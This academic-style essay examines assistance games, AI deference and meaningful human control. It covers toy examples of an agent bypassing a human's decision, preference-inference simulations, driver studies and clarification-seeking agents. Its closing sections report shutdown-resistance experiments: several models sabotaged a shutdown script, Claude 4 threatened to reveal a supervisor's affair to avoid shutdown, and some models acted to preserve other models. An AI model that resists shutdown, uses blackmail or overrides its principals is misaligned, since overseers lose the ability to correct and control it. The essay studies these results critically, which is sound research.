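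Suppose that in the file example Rob can look up the version of Alice's operating system. Rob then has all of Alice's information and can run each program exactly when it will work, for an average payoff of 2. Without messages, the best it could do by relying on her answers was 1.75. The gain comes entirely from legacy programs, which Rob now runs only on version 1.0. For modern programs, deferring already gave the best result, so bypassing Alice does just as well as asking her. Rob no longer needs her answers, but only because it has more information. Alice is as rational as before and wants the same things.

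*The Veto Variable* describes deference under this limitation as "hostage to the information architecture". One response is to keep the file from Rob, though the bug-fixing example shows that restricting what an agent sees can also make it ask less. Another is to let Rob tell Alice which program it has. Her decisions would then also achieve 2, so Rob would gain nothing by looking up the version and bypassing her. But the two options would only be tied, so if reading Rob's message takes Alice a moment and the lookup takes no time, Rob would do better to look up the version and bypass her.

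The extra source need not concern preferences. In the file example, both players know from the start how much Alice values every outcome, and the missing fact is a version number. In the argument about fully updated deference, the agent learns the human's values by studying her. In the file example, the agent already knows Alice's values perfectly and no longer needs to defer once it knows enough about her computer.

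### Her decision and her reasons

Dual tracking requires the system to keep the human's beliefs in line with the facts and its own behaviour in line with her reasons. The two requirements are linked, because her decision expresses her reasons only through what she believes. The file example separates the decision she would make if Rob always asked from the one her reasons favour given all the facts:

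| Case | Her decision if Rob always asks | What her reasons favour | Optimal pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, legacy | stop | run | run |
| 1.0, modern | stop | stop | stop |
| 2.0, legacy | run | stop | run |
| 2.0, modern | run | run | run |

An agent that always asks follows her decision in all four cases and her reasons in two. The outcome under the optimal pair agrees with her reasons in three. The two policies differ only in the first row, where the optimal pair overrides a refusal that she would withdraw if she knew about the program. But the optimal pair doesn't fully track her reasons either. Rob runs a legacy program whichever version she has, and would have run it even if her version had made the run pointless, so one of Nozick's conditionals fails.

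When a person's decision conflicts with her reasons, the agent can't follow both. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give grounds for objecting to either choice. They hold that a person in the loop without enough information lacks meaningful control, so a refusal based on ignorance has limited authority. Yet an agent that acts on her reasons without her knowledge gives her no part in the decision. Their requirement is therefore a reason to tell her the facts where possible. If Rob tells Alice that the program is legacy, the second and third columns of the table match in every row, and Rob can follow both her decision and her reasons.

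If Rob can't tell Alice which of the two it followed, she can't easily check. Suppose she is on version 1.0, and Rob runs a program without asking and deletes the files. She can work out that the program was legacy, since a modern one would have crashed her computer, but she can't tell whether Rob ran it because it was legacy or would have run any program. Emmons and colleagues prove that a human who knows the agent's policy and the structure of the game can form calibrated beliefs about the world, even when the agent interferes with her observations. That helps Alice interpret what Rob does, but it assumes she already knows the policy, which is what she needs to verify.

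An engineer or auditor is better placed if they have a record of what Rob saw, the version of Alice's system, and a copy of Rob to test. They can give the copy a modern program instead and see whether it asks. Rob also has a record of what it saw, but its report helps only someone who already has reason to trust Rob.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a similar division of labour in aviation. A collision avoidance system coordinates with nearby aircraft faster than a pilot can, and in a split-second emergency the pilot's default policy is to defer to it, though he can override it. The pilot's duty is to check beforehand, or have others check, that the system will allow him to do what he ought to do, not to audit it during the emergency. The system's designers have a duty to make such checks possible.

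## Simulations of agents that infer what the human wants

An assistance agent's errors could shrink or grow as it learns about the human from her behaviour. Researchers have studied this mainly by simulation. They choose a reward function, program an artificial human to act on it, and check how well an agent infers it.

### Orders that the agent may refuse

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) replaces the single decision of the off-switch game with a long series of orders. In each round, a noisily rational human orders one of several actions, and the agent takes that action or a different one. The rounds are independent, so the agent's choice in one round doesn't limit what it can do later. Each action has a list of features, such as a hotel's price and noise level, and its reward is the sum of those features weighted by the human's parameter θ. The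 agent estimates θ from all the human's orders so far, including the current one, and takes the best action under that estimate.

An agent's obedience is the probability that it does what the human ordered. Its "autonomy advantage" is the expected reward of its own choice minus that of the action she ordered. A blindly obedient agent has an advantage of zero because it always does what she ordered, even when she is mistaken. The optimal agent acts on the mean of its posterior belief about θ. Its advantage is never negative, since following the order is always one of its options. Milli and colleagues prove that this agent obeys every order only if the human is rational.

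Suppose Alice orders the better of two hotels 90% of the time, and the better one is worth 10 more to her. Once Rob has learned what she wants, it can book the better hotel every time. Rob then obeys 90% of her orders and gains an average of 0.1 × 10 = 1 per booking over always obeying. If Alice were right only 70% of the time, the eventual gain would be 3, but Rob would need more orders to learn what she wants because each one would be weaker evidence. In the simulations, which have ten actions and ten features, obedience likewise falls as the agent learns, until it follows only optimal orders.

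Obedience in this sense differs from deference, because the order doesn't bind the agent and the agent may obey only because it agrees. Each order still affects what the agent does, but less as orders accumulate. After a thousand consistent orders, Rob tracks Alice's settled preferences but no longer tracks her decisions, so a single unusual order won't change Rob's booking, even if she has a good reason that Rob's model leaves out.

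### Choosing an estimator

The optimal agent needs a full posterior, which takes a lot of computation in complex settings. Milli and colleagues compare it with two methods that need less. A maximum likelihood agent uses the θ that makes the human's orders most probable and has no prior. A maximum a posteriori agent combines the orders with a prior and uses the most probable θ.

The maximum likelihood agent is the most obedient at the start. It follows the human's first order whenever any of these agents does. It has no prior and only one order to fit, so the most likely θ is one that makes that order the best choice. (Larger weights always make the order more probable, so Milli and colleagues have to cap them.) An agent with a prior may treat the order as a mistake. For example, if Rob starts with a prior that guests want quiet and Alice's first order is for a loud hotel, Rob may book a quiet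 one.

The maximum likelihood agent is also unaffected by a wrong estimate of how error-prone the human is. In the noisily rational model, the probability of an order depends only on θ divided by β, the measure of her error-proneness. If Rob believes that β is twice its true value, all of Rob's estimated weights double too, which leaves the ranking of hotels and the booking unchanged. The optimal agent is affected because its prior fixes the scale of the weights. The more error-prone it believes her to be, the less it relies on her orders relative to its prior.

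This robustness doesn't extend to the off-switch game, where, by Theorem 2, an inflated β can stop the agent from deferring. It also applies only to the amount of random error, not to human errors that follow a pattern.

### Missing and irrelevant features

When Milli and colleagues removed features from the agent's model, the agent obeyed less than it should have, and in some cases it would have earned more by following every order. When they added irrelevant features, the agent obeyed more than it would have with the correct model, but it still did better than it would have by following every order.

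A small calculation shows how a missing feature does this. Suppose Alice cares equally about how quiet a hotel is and how well it treats its staff. Each time she chooses between two hotels, the differences on these two features are independent and normally distributed with the same spread. She orders the worse hotel a tenth of the time, at random. After many orders, the results are as follows, where 0 is the value of choosing at random and 100 is the value of always choosing the better hotel:

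| | Value to Alice | How often Rob obeys |
|---|---|---|
| Rob always obeys | 80 | 100% |
| Rob's model includes both features | 100 | 90% |
| Rob's model includes only quiet | 71 | 70% |

In the last row, Rob has learned everything its model allows. It still overrides Alice whenever the staff's treatment outweighs the noise, because it treats those orders as mistakes. Whether she would be better off with blind obedience depends on how much is missing from Rob's model and how often she errs. If she cared equally about ten features and Rob's model lacked one, Rob would score about 95, compared with the 80 she gets from blind obedience.

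The problem can appear with the first order, because the agent never follows an order to take an action that isn't best under any value of θ. If its model has a single feature, only the actions with the most and the least of that feature can be best. With ten actions to choose from, the agent would treat orders to take the other eight as mistakes, whatever the human wanted. In the simulated setting with all ten features, each of the ten actions is best for some θ.

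Irrelevant features have the opposite effect because they give the agent more ways to explain an order. Suppose Alice orders the worse hotel by mistake, and that hotel has a blue door. If Rob's model includes door colour, Rob can infer that she likes blue doors and obey. This excess obedience is temporary, because further orders push the weight on colour towards zero. But Rob can't learn a weight for a feature that the model lacks, however many orders Alice gives. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to include too many features rather than too few.

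They also propose a test for missing features. The agent obeys its first ten orders and checks whether each ordered action is the best choice under an estimate of θ based on that order alone. If too many orders fail this check, the agent keeps obeying. In the simulations, the test helped agents with missing features and did no lasting harm to the others. But it catches large omissions better than small ones. An agent that lacked only one of the ten features would pass every time, because each of the ten actions is still best for some θ over the other nine. Carey's agent also passes this kind of trial period, by representing a good action and a bad one as the same.

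### Humans with systematic biases

Later simulations replaced random error with biases that psychologists have found in people. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated humans who were short-sighted, optimistic, loss-averse or too sure of their control over chance events. When the agent treated such a human as noisily rational, its estimate of her reward could end up worse than its prior. An agent that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did better than one that assumed noisy rationality.

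They also found that a biased human can be easier to learn from than a rational one if the agent knows her bias. In their driving example, a rational driver merges and stays in her lane whether or not she likes speed, so the agent can't learn that preference from her behaviour. A short-sighted driver who likes speed reveals it by starting to overtake on the right. In randomly generated decision problems with 64 possible reward functions, every type of bias except a prospect-theory model of loss aversion had some strength at which the agent learned more than it did from a rational human. An agent can therefore sometimes infer a human's reasons better when she responds to them less well.

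An agent can also be wrong about what the human was able to choose. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of a shopper who picks a package with flashy wrapping because she couldn't properly evaluate the cheaper one. A robot that assumes she compared both will conclude that she values flashy wrapping. In the most extreme case, this kind of error leads the robot to infer the opposite of the human's true reward, but other cases are much less harmful.

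These results raised the question of how accurate the agent's model of the human has to be. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) gives two answers, the first of which is a worst case. When actions vary continuously, for any set of observed choices there is a possible human who differs arbitrarily little from the agent's model but whose true θ is very far from the agent's estimate. The proof changes this human's behaviour at exactly the actions the agent observed, a situation Hong et al. consider unlikely in practice.

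The second answer applies when her choice probabilities vary smoothly with θ. Roughly, as the reward for something rises, an option that has become less attractive to her must not become more attractive again. Then

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × error in the human model

where c measures how sharply her choices distinguish one θ from another. The error in the human model is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two probability distributions, averaged over the situations she encounters. Halving the model's error halves the bound. In grid worlds and a moon-landing game, with both simulated biases and demonstrations by real people, Hong and colleagues found that small errors in the human model led to only small errors in the inferred reward.

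This is compatible with the failures that Chan and colleagues found, which came from assuming the wrong type of bias. But the theorem assumes that enough of the human's behaviour would identify θ, so it doesn't cover the choice between a rational and an anti-rational Alice. If the model gives zero probability to something she does, the divergence is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. A small error in θ can also cause a large loss, because some environments amplify small disagreements about reward. Hong and colleagues measure the error in θ itself for that reason.

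### Building houses in Minecraft

Until recently, researchers could solve assistance games only when there were a handful of possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to help people build houses in Minecraft, where there are more than 10^400 possible goals. Only the human sees the blueprint of the house, but both can move, place blocks and break them. The shared reward is the reduction in the number of changes needed to finish the house, so a correct change earns 1 and an incorrect one loses 1.

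Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that learns from reward without planning ahead. Early in training, most of the agent's guesses about where to put a block were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding the agent only for its own changes and adding a bonus for correct blocks raised the share of the house it built to just 7%. The researchers warn that rewarding an agent only for its own changes could be dangerous, since it might gain by stopping the human from acting and taking those actions itself.

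AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network takes the history of the game and predicts which block belongs in each position and what the human will do next. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, a program for chess and Go, then uses these predictions to simulate possible continuations and choose an action. The network learns by playing many games with a simulated human and comparing its predictions with the true blueprint afterwards. These predictions replace the theory's exact Bayesian update, so how well the network's confidence matches the evidence depends on what it has learned.

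The simulated human therefore matters a great deal. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight simulated humans with recordings of five people playing 18 games. Those that only maximised reward predicted people's actions badly and built much faster than people do. The best one that only imitated people predicted their actions well but built too slowly, finishing 71% of a house in 20 minutes while people finished 95%. One that combined imitation and planning finished 91% and predicted actions almost as well, so they used it to train the final agent. Agents trained with the reward-maximising simulated humans, one of which approximated the noisily rational human of the theorems, did worst overall when paired with the full range of simulated humans.

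They then compared the final agent with two that learned by imitation. The first learned to continue what a simulated builder was doing, much as a code-completion tool does. The second had the same training and then learned from recordings of an expert human assistant, as in the first stage of training many chatbots. Each agent played with the simulated human:

| Agent | House completed | Blocks the human placed or broke | Share built by the agent |
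|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | none |
| Continues the builder's actions | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also imitates an expert assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

In a small study, sixteen people did a practice round and then built the same house four times: alone, with the agent that imitated an expert, with AssistanceZero, and with an expert human assistant. The order varied, and participants were not told which assistant they had. On average, they rated the helpfulness of AssistanceZero at 3.1 out of 5, the imitating agent at 1.7 and the human expert at 4.0. They also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than when building alone. The study did not include an agent trained on human ratings of its behaviour, as most chatbots are, because Laidlaw and colleagues could not easily apply that method to the game.

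The agent learned from some corrections. In one example, it built the walls a block too high, the human broke one of the extra blocks, and the agent removed the rest. Participants praised this, and the survey asked whether the agent learned from its mistakes, but Laidlaw and colleagues did not count how often it accepted a correction or rebuilt what someone had broken. The game has no off switch, so a player who wanted the agent to stop could only undo its work. The results are evidence that an agent can infer goals on a large scale, but not that such an agent would let someone switch it off.

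### Games with exact solutions

AssistanceZero comes without a guarantee. Two papers from 2026 prove guarantees for narrower classes of game.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, study games in which one well-chosen human action can fully reveal the human's goal to the agent. In their example, two blocks are already stacked, and the human and the agent will each add one more. The goal is either to have both new blocks at the side or to have one at the side and one on top. Suppose the human wants both at the side and the agent gives that goal a prior probability of 0.25.

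1. She puts her block at the side, the only correct move for her goal.
2. An agent that assumes she acts as if alone would expect this move for certain under her goal, and half the time under the other goal.
3. Its probability for her goal rises to 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.5 × 0.75) = 0.4, which is still below one half.
4. It puts its own block on top and completes the wrong shape.

If she puts her block on top instead, the agent puts its own at the side, which completes the same wrong shape. If the agent's prior for her goal is below one third, she can't get what she wants.

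An agent that expects the human to teach it does better. If she wanted the mixed shape, she would put her block on top, because that move leaves no doubt about her goal. When she puts it at the side instead, the agent infers that she wants both blocks there and completes the right shape, whatever its prior. The method gives an optimal solution if every goal has its own signal, signalling loses no reward, and both players are almost perfectly rational. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call the resulting agent corrigible, by which they mean that the human can steer it to any goal, not that it accepts shutdown.

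The advantage depends on her knowing the code. If she doesn't teach, and chooses at random when either move would suit her, then with the same prior the agent that expects teaching builds the wrong shape in 0.75 × 0.5 = 37.5% of games, while the one that assumes she acts alone is wrong in 25%. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that their agent still leaves her more control, since she can get any shape once she understands how it reads her moves. That control helps with tracking, but only for a person who has learned the code.

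*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies repeated games in which the human and the agent have to develop a shared code. In each round, the human sees her current preference and acts, the agent sees her action and responds, and both see the reward. The paper gives efficient algorithms whose average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. The shortfall from that 63% level shrinks slowly. Halving it takes roughly 16 times as many rounds, or four times as many if the two agree beforehand on a way to signal a change of policy. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage unless two classes of computational problems that most experts believe to be different are the same.

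The restrictions are substantial. There are finitely many preferences and actions, and each side acts once per round. The human's preferences may change between rounds, but the agent's actions cannot influence them. The agent observes the reward, unlike a CIRL agent. The human must also follow a prescribed algorithm, which is as unrealistic here as it was in CIRL. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave open the case where one preference stays fixed over a long interaction, as in the Minecraft game.

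### Preferences that the experimenter supplies

Simulation is a good way to test Nozick's conditionals, because a researcher can change what the human wants and run the game again. Laidlaw and colleagues did this with 1,000 games and houses the agent hadn't seen in training. When the blueprint changed, the agent built something different, which is direct evidence that its behaviour depends on the simulated human's preferences.

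A simulated human has a reward function only because somebody wrote one, so a simulation isn't evidence about reasons. Chan and colleagues didn't use real people because nobody can observe a person's true reward function, and an experimenter who infers it from the person's behaviour may make the same mistaken assumptions as the agent. In a simulation, the experimenter avoids this problem by specifying the reward function in advance. But this assumes that a person has a single utility function, and Spizzirri raises the question of whether a person has one at all.

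In a simulation of Kozlovski's gambler, an agent could infer the gambler's programmed preferences perfectly, but this would not show whether wanting to gamble gave him a reason to go to the casino.

The difficulty remains with real participants if the experimenter also tells them what to want. In the Minecraft study, each of the sixteen participants received a blueprint and built what it showed. If one of them had disliked the roof and had good reason to prefer another, an agent that worked this out and built the better roof would have scored worse.

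## Studies of drivers and of current AI agents

Drivers have their own reasons, so researchers don't have to write a reward function for them. Studies of driving can therefore test whether a person's interventions are good evidence of her reasons, which proofs and simulations assume. Studies of current AI agents can show whether systems people use behave as an assistance agent would. Both kinds of study record what happened, but tracking also concerns what would have happened if the person's reasons had been different.

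### What Tesla users expected of their cars

Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024), in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, looked for tracking in interviews with users of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" Beta, which steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver supervises. Of 103 interviews from an earlier study, 99 were usable. The researchers searched the transcripts for passages where a word for a driving task, such as "brake", came shortly before a word about safety or trust. They then judged from each passage whether the car had done what the driver expected. When a driver wanted a smooth lane change, for example, the car tracked her reason if she found the change smooth.

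Added up over accelerating, braking, changing lanes and keeping to a lane, the passages divide as follows:

| Driver's perception | Car tracked her reasons | Car did not |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 41 | 13 |
| Unsafe | 0 | 37 |
| Trust | 22 | 2 |
| Lack of trust | 1 | 9 |

Whenever drivers felt unsafe, the car had failed to do what they expected. But they also described feeling safe in 13 of the 50 passages about safety where it had failed. Some felt safe because they could take over quickly. One kept a foot near the accelerator in case the car braked suddenly. Others thought the car drove better than they did. One of these drivers recalled it moving into a lane that didn't look faster but turned out to be faster ten seconds later.

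Suryana and colleagues count that lane change as a failure to track because the driver didn't expect it. But if the driver wanted to arrive sooner, the car served that more distal reason. Their measure covers proximal reasons, so it can count a car as failing even when the car has served a person's broader plan better than she could.

Part of the association in the table also comes from the method, because the driver's feeling and the evidence about tracking came from the same passage. A driver who complains that hard braking frightened her, for example, has also revealed that she didn't want it. Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that they considered only the driver's reasons and that the interviews record perceptions, which may differ from what happened on the road.

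### Why drivers take over

The earlier study, Nordhoff and De Winter (2023), in *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, had asked the same users when and why they switched the automation off. Many did so because they expected it to fail, or because it steered erratically, chose the wrong lane or ran a red light. But they also took over because they:

- enjoyed driving;
- were in a hurry;
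- wanted to test the limits of a new software release;
- felt embarrassed by how the car was behaving;
- had an uncomfortable passenger, or feared angering other drivers.

The last of these interventions partly expresses other people's reasons. The automation could also switch itself off, sometimes because it detected an inattentive driver and sometimes for no reason the driver could identify.

This variety weakens the inference that an assistance agent would draw from a takeover. Suppose that 10% of a car's lane changes are bad, and that the driver takes over after 90% of the bad ones. Suppose she also takes over after 20% of the good ones, for unrelated reasons. The probability that a lane change was bad, given that she took over, is

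(0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 1/3

Two thirds of her takeovers then give no grounds for changing how the car changes lanes. They aren't mistakes either, since a driver who takes the wheel because she enjoys driving is acting on a good reason. A car that modelled her as noisily rational and considered only the quality of its own driving would treat these takeovers as errors and so have less reason to defer to her, as Rob did when Alice objected to the strike.

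### Feeling understood by a car that follows a fixed path

In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) measured what drivers did separately from what they felt. Twenty-four people aged 23 to 36, recruited mainly through the university at Delft, wore virtual reality headsets and steered a simulated car along a rural road. The car kept to 50 km/h, and the participants had to overtake slower vehicles despite oncoming traffic. In every trial with automation, the car followed a pre-recorded path towards a motorcyclist it had supposedly failed to detect, and would cause a collision unless the driver intervened.

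The experiment compared two ways of dividing control:

- **Haptic shared control.** The driver and the automation both apply force to the steering wheel, so she can feel what it is trying to do and correct it continuously.
- **Traded control.** The automation steers until the driver pushes the wheel with more than a small force. It then gives her full authority, and gradually takes over again after she relaxes her grip for more than a second.

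Traded control works much like an off switch. The car yields to any firm push from the driver, but it has no beliefs about what the driver wants, so it defers only as a coffee machine with an off switch does.

Each participant drove once without automation and four times in each mode. After each automated trial, they rated seven statements from 1 to 10, including that the car understood their intentions, that they had sufficient control, and that they felt responsible. George and colleagues derived most of these statements from proposed properties of systems under meaningful human control. They compared the ratings with measurements from the simulator, such as reaction time, the number of takeovers, and how strongly the driver and the automation pushed against each other.

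Drivers using shared control reacted faster to the failure, needed less peak force and kept a longer time to collision. They also took over more often, although George and colleagues had to define a takeover differently in each mode. Of 15 predicted relationships between a measurement and a rating of how drivers felt, only one held: the more the driver and the automation pushed against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood her. Slower reactions went with a stronger feeling of control, the opposite of the prediction. The number of takeovers had no detectable relationship with any rating, though with 24 participants the study could have missed one.

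The car's path did not depend on what the driver wanted. George and colleagues point out that the car never understood anyone, because its controller had fixed settings and didn't adapt. Drivers' sense of being understood still varied, and George and colleagues suggest that designers could produce it simply by tuning the steering forces. A high rating is therefore poor evidence that the car itself tracks a driver's reasons. The driver and the car together did respond to one such reason, since the driver could steer round the motorcyclist, but only the driver was receptive to it.

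In the simulator, swerving away from the motorcyclist was a clear sign of the driver's reasons, because the researchers had created the danger and knew what she would want to avoid. On a real road, a takeover has many possible causes, and a driver who doesn't take over may be content, inattentive or convinced that the car knows better.

### Training an agent to ask

None of the studies below gives evidence that a developer trained the models by solving an assistance game; they describe other training methods. For agents that search the web and write long reports, *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lists reinforcement learning for search, further training on agent tasks, and training with evolving scoring rubrics.

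Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, use two direct rewards to teach a language model to ask questions:

1. After the model asks a question and the user replies, a separate fixed model estimates how much the reply raises the probability of the known correct answer. The larger the increase, the larger the reward.
2. At the end, the model receives a bonus or penalty that depends on whether the query carries the label "ambiguous".

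The reward for informative replies resembles the value of information in Good's theorem, but trainers need to have the correct answer already to calculate it. The bonus teaches the model when to ask without requiring it to be uncertain about anyone's preferences. An assistance agent asks because the reply could lead it to a better action, whereas a model trained with these rewards could ask in the same situations because similar questions earned rewards in training.

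Training of this general kind can have a large effect. The agent in *CLEAT* (2026), which learned to seek clarification, asked before answering 85.6% of vague instructions in one test set. It correctly decided whether to ask for 84% of vague and complete instructions combined. A high rate of asking can therefore be a trained skill, and doesn't show that the agent is solving an assistance game.

### Are models calibrated about what people mean?

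An agent is calibrated if the things it considers 70% likely turn out to be true about 70% of the time. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested calibration for a simple kind of intention, which puzzle piece a person means. A human sees a target pattern of four pieces and describes them one at a time. The model can't see the target and has to pick each described piece from 24 similar ones.

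The result depended on how the researchers measured the model's confidence. The probabilities it assigned to its choices averaged 97%, but only 53% of the choices were correct. When the researchers asked it separately how likely each piece was to be the intended one, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 44 percentage points to 15. Even then, its confidence only modestly predicted which placements were wrong.

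As instructions went from very precise to vague, the models' errors rose from 0% to 77%, and the uncertainty in their separately stated beliefs rose from the equivalent of about 4 equally likely pieces to about 16. When the researchers added pieces that were easy to confuse with the right one, errors rose from 19% to 50%, but the stated uncertainty barely changed. An agent with this weakness would be overconfident when the options look alike, and a designer who checked only how it responded to vague instructions wouldn't notice.

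*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents' stated confidence consistently exceeded their success rate under all three methods tested. This is evidence of overconfidence about completing tasks, which differs from overconfidence about preferences because an agent can know what a user wants and still fail to deliver it. The uncertainty in the puzzle experiment is closer to that in an assistance game, but identifying a pink spiral is much easier than working out what somebody values.

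### Do they ask when they are unsure?

In the same experiment, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on only 3.5% of instructions and GPT-5 on only 16.7%. Even when the models were most uncertain, they usually went ahead without asking. The information needed to decide whether to ask was partly available, but it had little influence on what they did. This looks more like a failure of reactivity to reasons than of receptivity to them.

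Other experiments gave models longer tasks with information missing. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), three models each attempted 100 office tasks with a tool for asking the user questions. GPT-5.2 used it at least once in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash never. The first question typically came about halfway through the work, when an agent may already have acted on a wrong assumption. Asking more often isn't always better. Among trials that contained questions, *LHAW* (2026) classifies 38% of GPT-5.2's as asking for more clarification than was needed and 31% of the Gemini models' as asking for too little.

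These rates also depend on the harness, the software that supplies a model with its tools and instructions. In *AM-Bench* (2026), the rate of asking varied about twice as much between harnesses as between models. The rate is therefore not a reliable measure of how uncertain a model is about its user.

*AM-Bench* also estimates how much agents benefit from having their questions answered. Clarification raised the share of work completed by an estimated 15.4 percentage points when the goal was unclear, but it raised compliance by only 4.5 points when the missing information concerned a constraint. By this estimate, asking helps agents find out what to do more than it helps them respect limits, which are what an off switch is meant to enforce.

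Wen and colleagues examined what agents do instead of asking. They collected conversations in which three junior researchers used such an agent for two weeks, and compared the first version of each question with the final one. In 176 of 203 cases, the final version added information, such as a time period, a technical term or the criteria for a good answer. Wen and colleagues then removed similar details from questions in three existing tests and gave both versions of each question to three agents.

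The agents' answers to the incomplete questions met the original requirements less well, but the evidence they cited supported their claims about as well as it did for the complete questions. The agents often failed to notice that something was missing, and when they did, they often continued without asking. Their searches relied less on the user's words and more on what the models had learned in training. An assistance agent without enough evidence about its user also relies on its prior, but it would ask the user if a quick question could correct that prior.

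Asking helps only if the person can judge the proposal. Poelitz and colleagues showed 210 people recorded turns from the puzzle task and asked whether the model had chosen the right piece. People who saw only the model's usual message accepted 78% of the wrong placements, and their judgements were no better than chance. When the message described the chosen piece precisely and also expressed doubt on turns the researchers knew were wrong, people accepted 36% of the wrong placements and 74% of the right ones. But warnings based on the model's own uncertainty could do more harm than good.

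In the off-switch game, an agent would have no positive incentive to defer to people whose approval was unrelated to the quality of its proposal. Describing the proposal to them accurately can restore that incentive.

### Stopping when told to

The largest shutdown experiment that Thorstad (2026) discusses in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* is by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. They gave thirteen models a series of maths problems, and the models ran a command to get each new one. Partway through, the models got a warning that running the command again would start a script to shut them down. Schlatter and colleagues counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

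Three of the most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of trials. When the user told them to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of trials when the instruction added that they should comply even if this interrupted the task. Its rate fell to 2% only when the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else.

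Schlatter and colleagues conclude that resistance can arise in some leading systems and be hard to remove. Thorstad thinks the results give little support to the claim that future systems would resist shutdown in a catastrophe, because they come from one study of a single task that involved no serious harm, and most of the persistent resistance came from one model. He also cites researchers at Google DeepMind who eliminated resistance in three models by explaining that complying meant continuing to run the command.

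Clear instructions solved the problem in that setting, but its cause is still uncertain. The models may have been unsure which instruction had priority. Or they may have followed Omohundro's reasoning, that a system can't finish its task once it is off, until a more explicit order outweighed it. In that case, resistance could return wherever nobody gives that order.

An assistance agent might also have resisted before anyone told it to comply. The user had asked for solutions to the maths problems, and nothing in the warning indicated that she wanted the work to stop. The shutdown script was therefore like an off switch pressed by lightning, which gives an agent no reason to defer. Once the user explicitly asked for compliance, an agent that trusted her judgement should have stopped. Grok 4's continued resistance is thus harder to reconcile with assistance than the three models' initial resistance.

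Other cases of resistance also have several possible explanations. Thorstad describes a test in which Claude 4 learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude then threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Fortune (2026) reported on University of California research in which models acted to preserve other models. The researchers suggested that the models might be imitating patterns in human writing or might have a general aversion to harming other agents. Neither explanation involves calculating what the user wants.

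### Changing the reason and keeping the instruction

Whether an agent stops when told to neither confirms nor refutes Theorem 1. An agent may comply because it has learned to obey, is indifferent to shutdown or is already sure what the user wants, and one that resists may not meet the theorem's assumptions. The same caution applies to the reports in 2026 of agents that exceeded what their operators had authorised. Such an agent might have misjudged what the operator wanted, been too confident that she would approve, or pursued an objective that left her wishes out.

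A more informative experiment would vary the human's reasons while keeping her instruction the same. Suppose Alice tells Rob, "Cancel the booking." In half the trials, earlier messages show that she is worried about money, and in the other half that she won't cross a picket line. Both kinds of Rob should cancel, so the test is what they propose next:

| | Alice is worried about money | Alice won't cross a picket line |
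|---|---|---|
| Rob only obeys | cancels, then makes its usual proposal | cancels, then makes the same proposal |
| Rob tracks her reasons | cancels, then proposes somewhere cheaper | cancels, then proposes a hotel without a strike |

None of the studies above made this comparison. The closest is a variant of the DeepMind experiment in which the researchers told the models that a more capable system would replace them. Thorstad treats this as giving the models the reason for the shutdown. All the models complied, but clear instructions had already eliminated resistance, so the added reason could not improve compliance. The experiment also did not test whether a different reason would have changed the models' other behavior. Wen and colleagues did roughly the reverse of the proposed experiment by keeping the user's underlying need fixed and removing details from her request, which shows how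 much an agent depends on her wording.

Asking the agent to explain itself would be a weaker test. Baum and colleagues observe that a manager can ask a subordinate whether he sees why something matters, and correct him in conversation if he doesn't. They doubt that this works reliably with an AI agent, because the conversation may not change its underlying dispositions. The agent might, for example, explain the reason correctly and then propose the usual hotel anyway.

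Even if Rob's proposals changed with Alice's reasons, it might not be deferring for the reason given in the theorems. To test this, researchers would also have to vary how much Rob knew about her preferences and how reliable her decisions were. Theorem 2 predicts that, other things being equal, Rob will defer less when it becomes more certain that the action is good, or when it learns that Alice's answers are less closely related to what she wants. An agent trained simply to obey would defer equally often in every condition. If Rob's deference changed as predicted, that would be evidence for the mechanism in the theorem.
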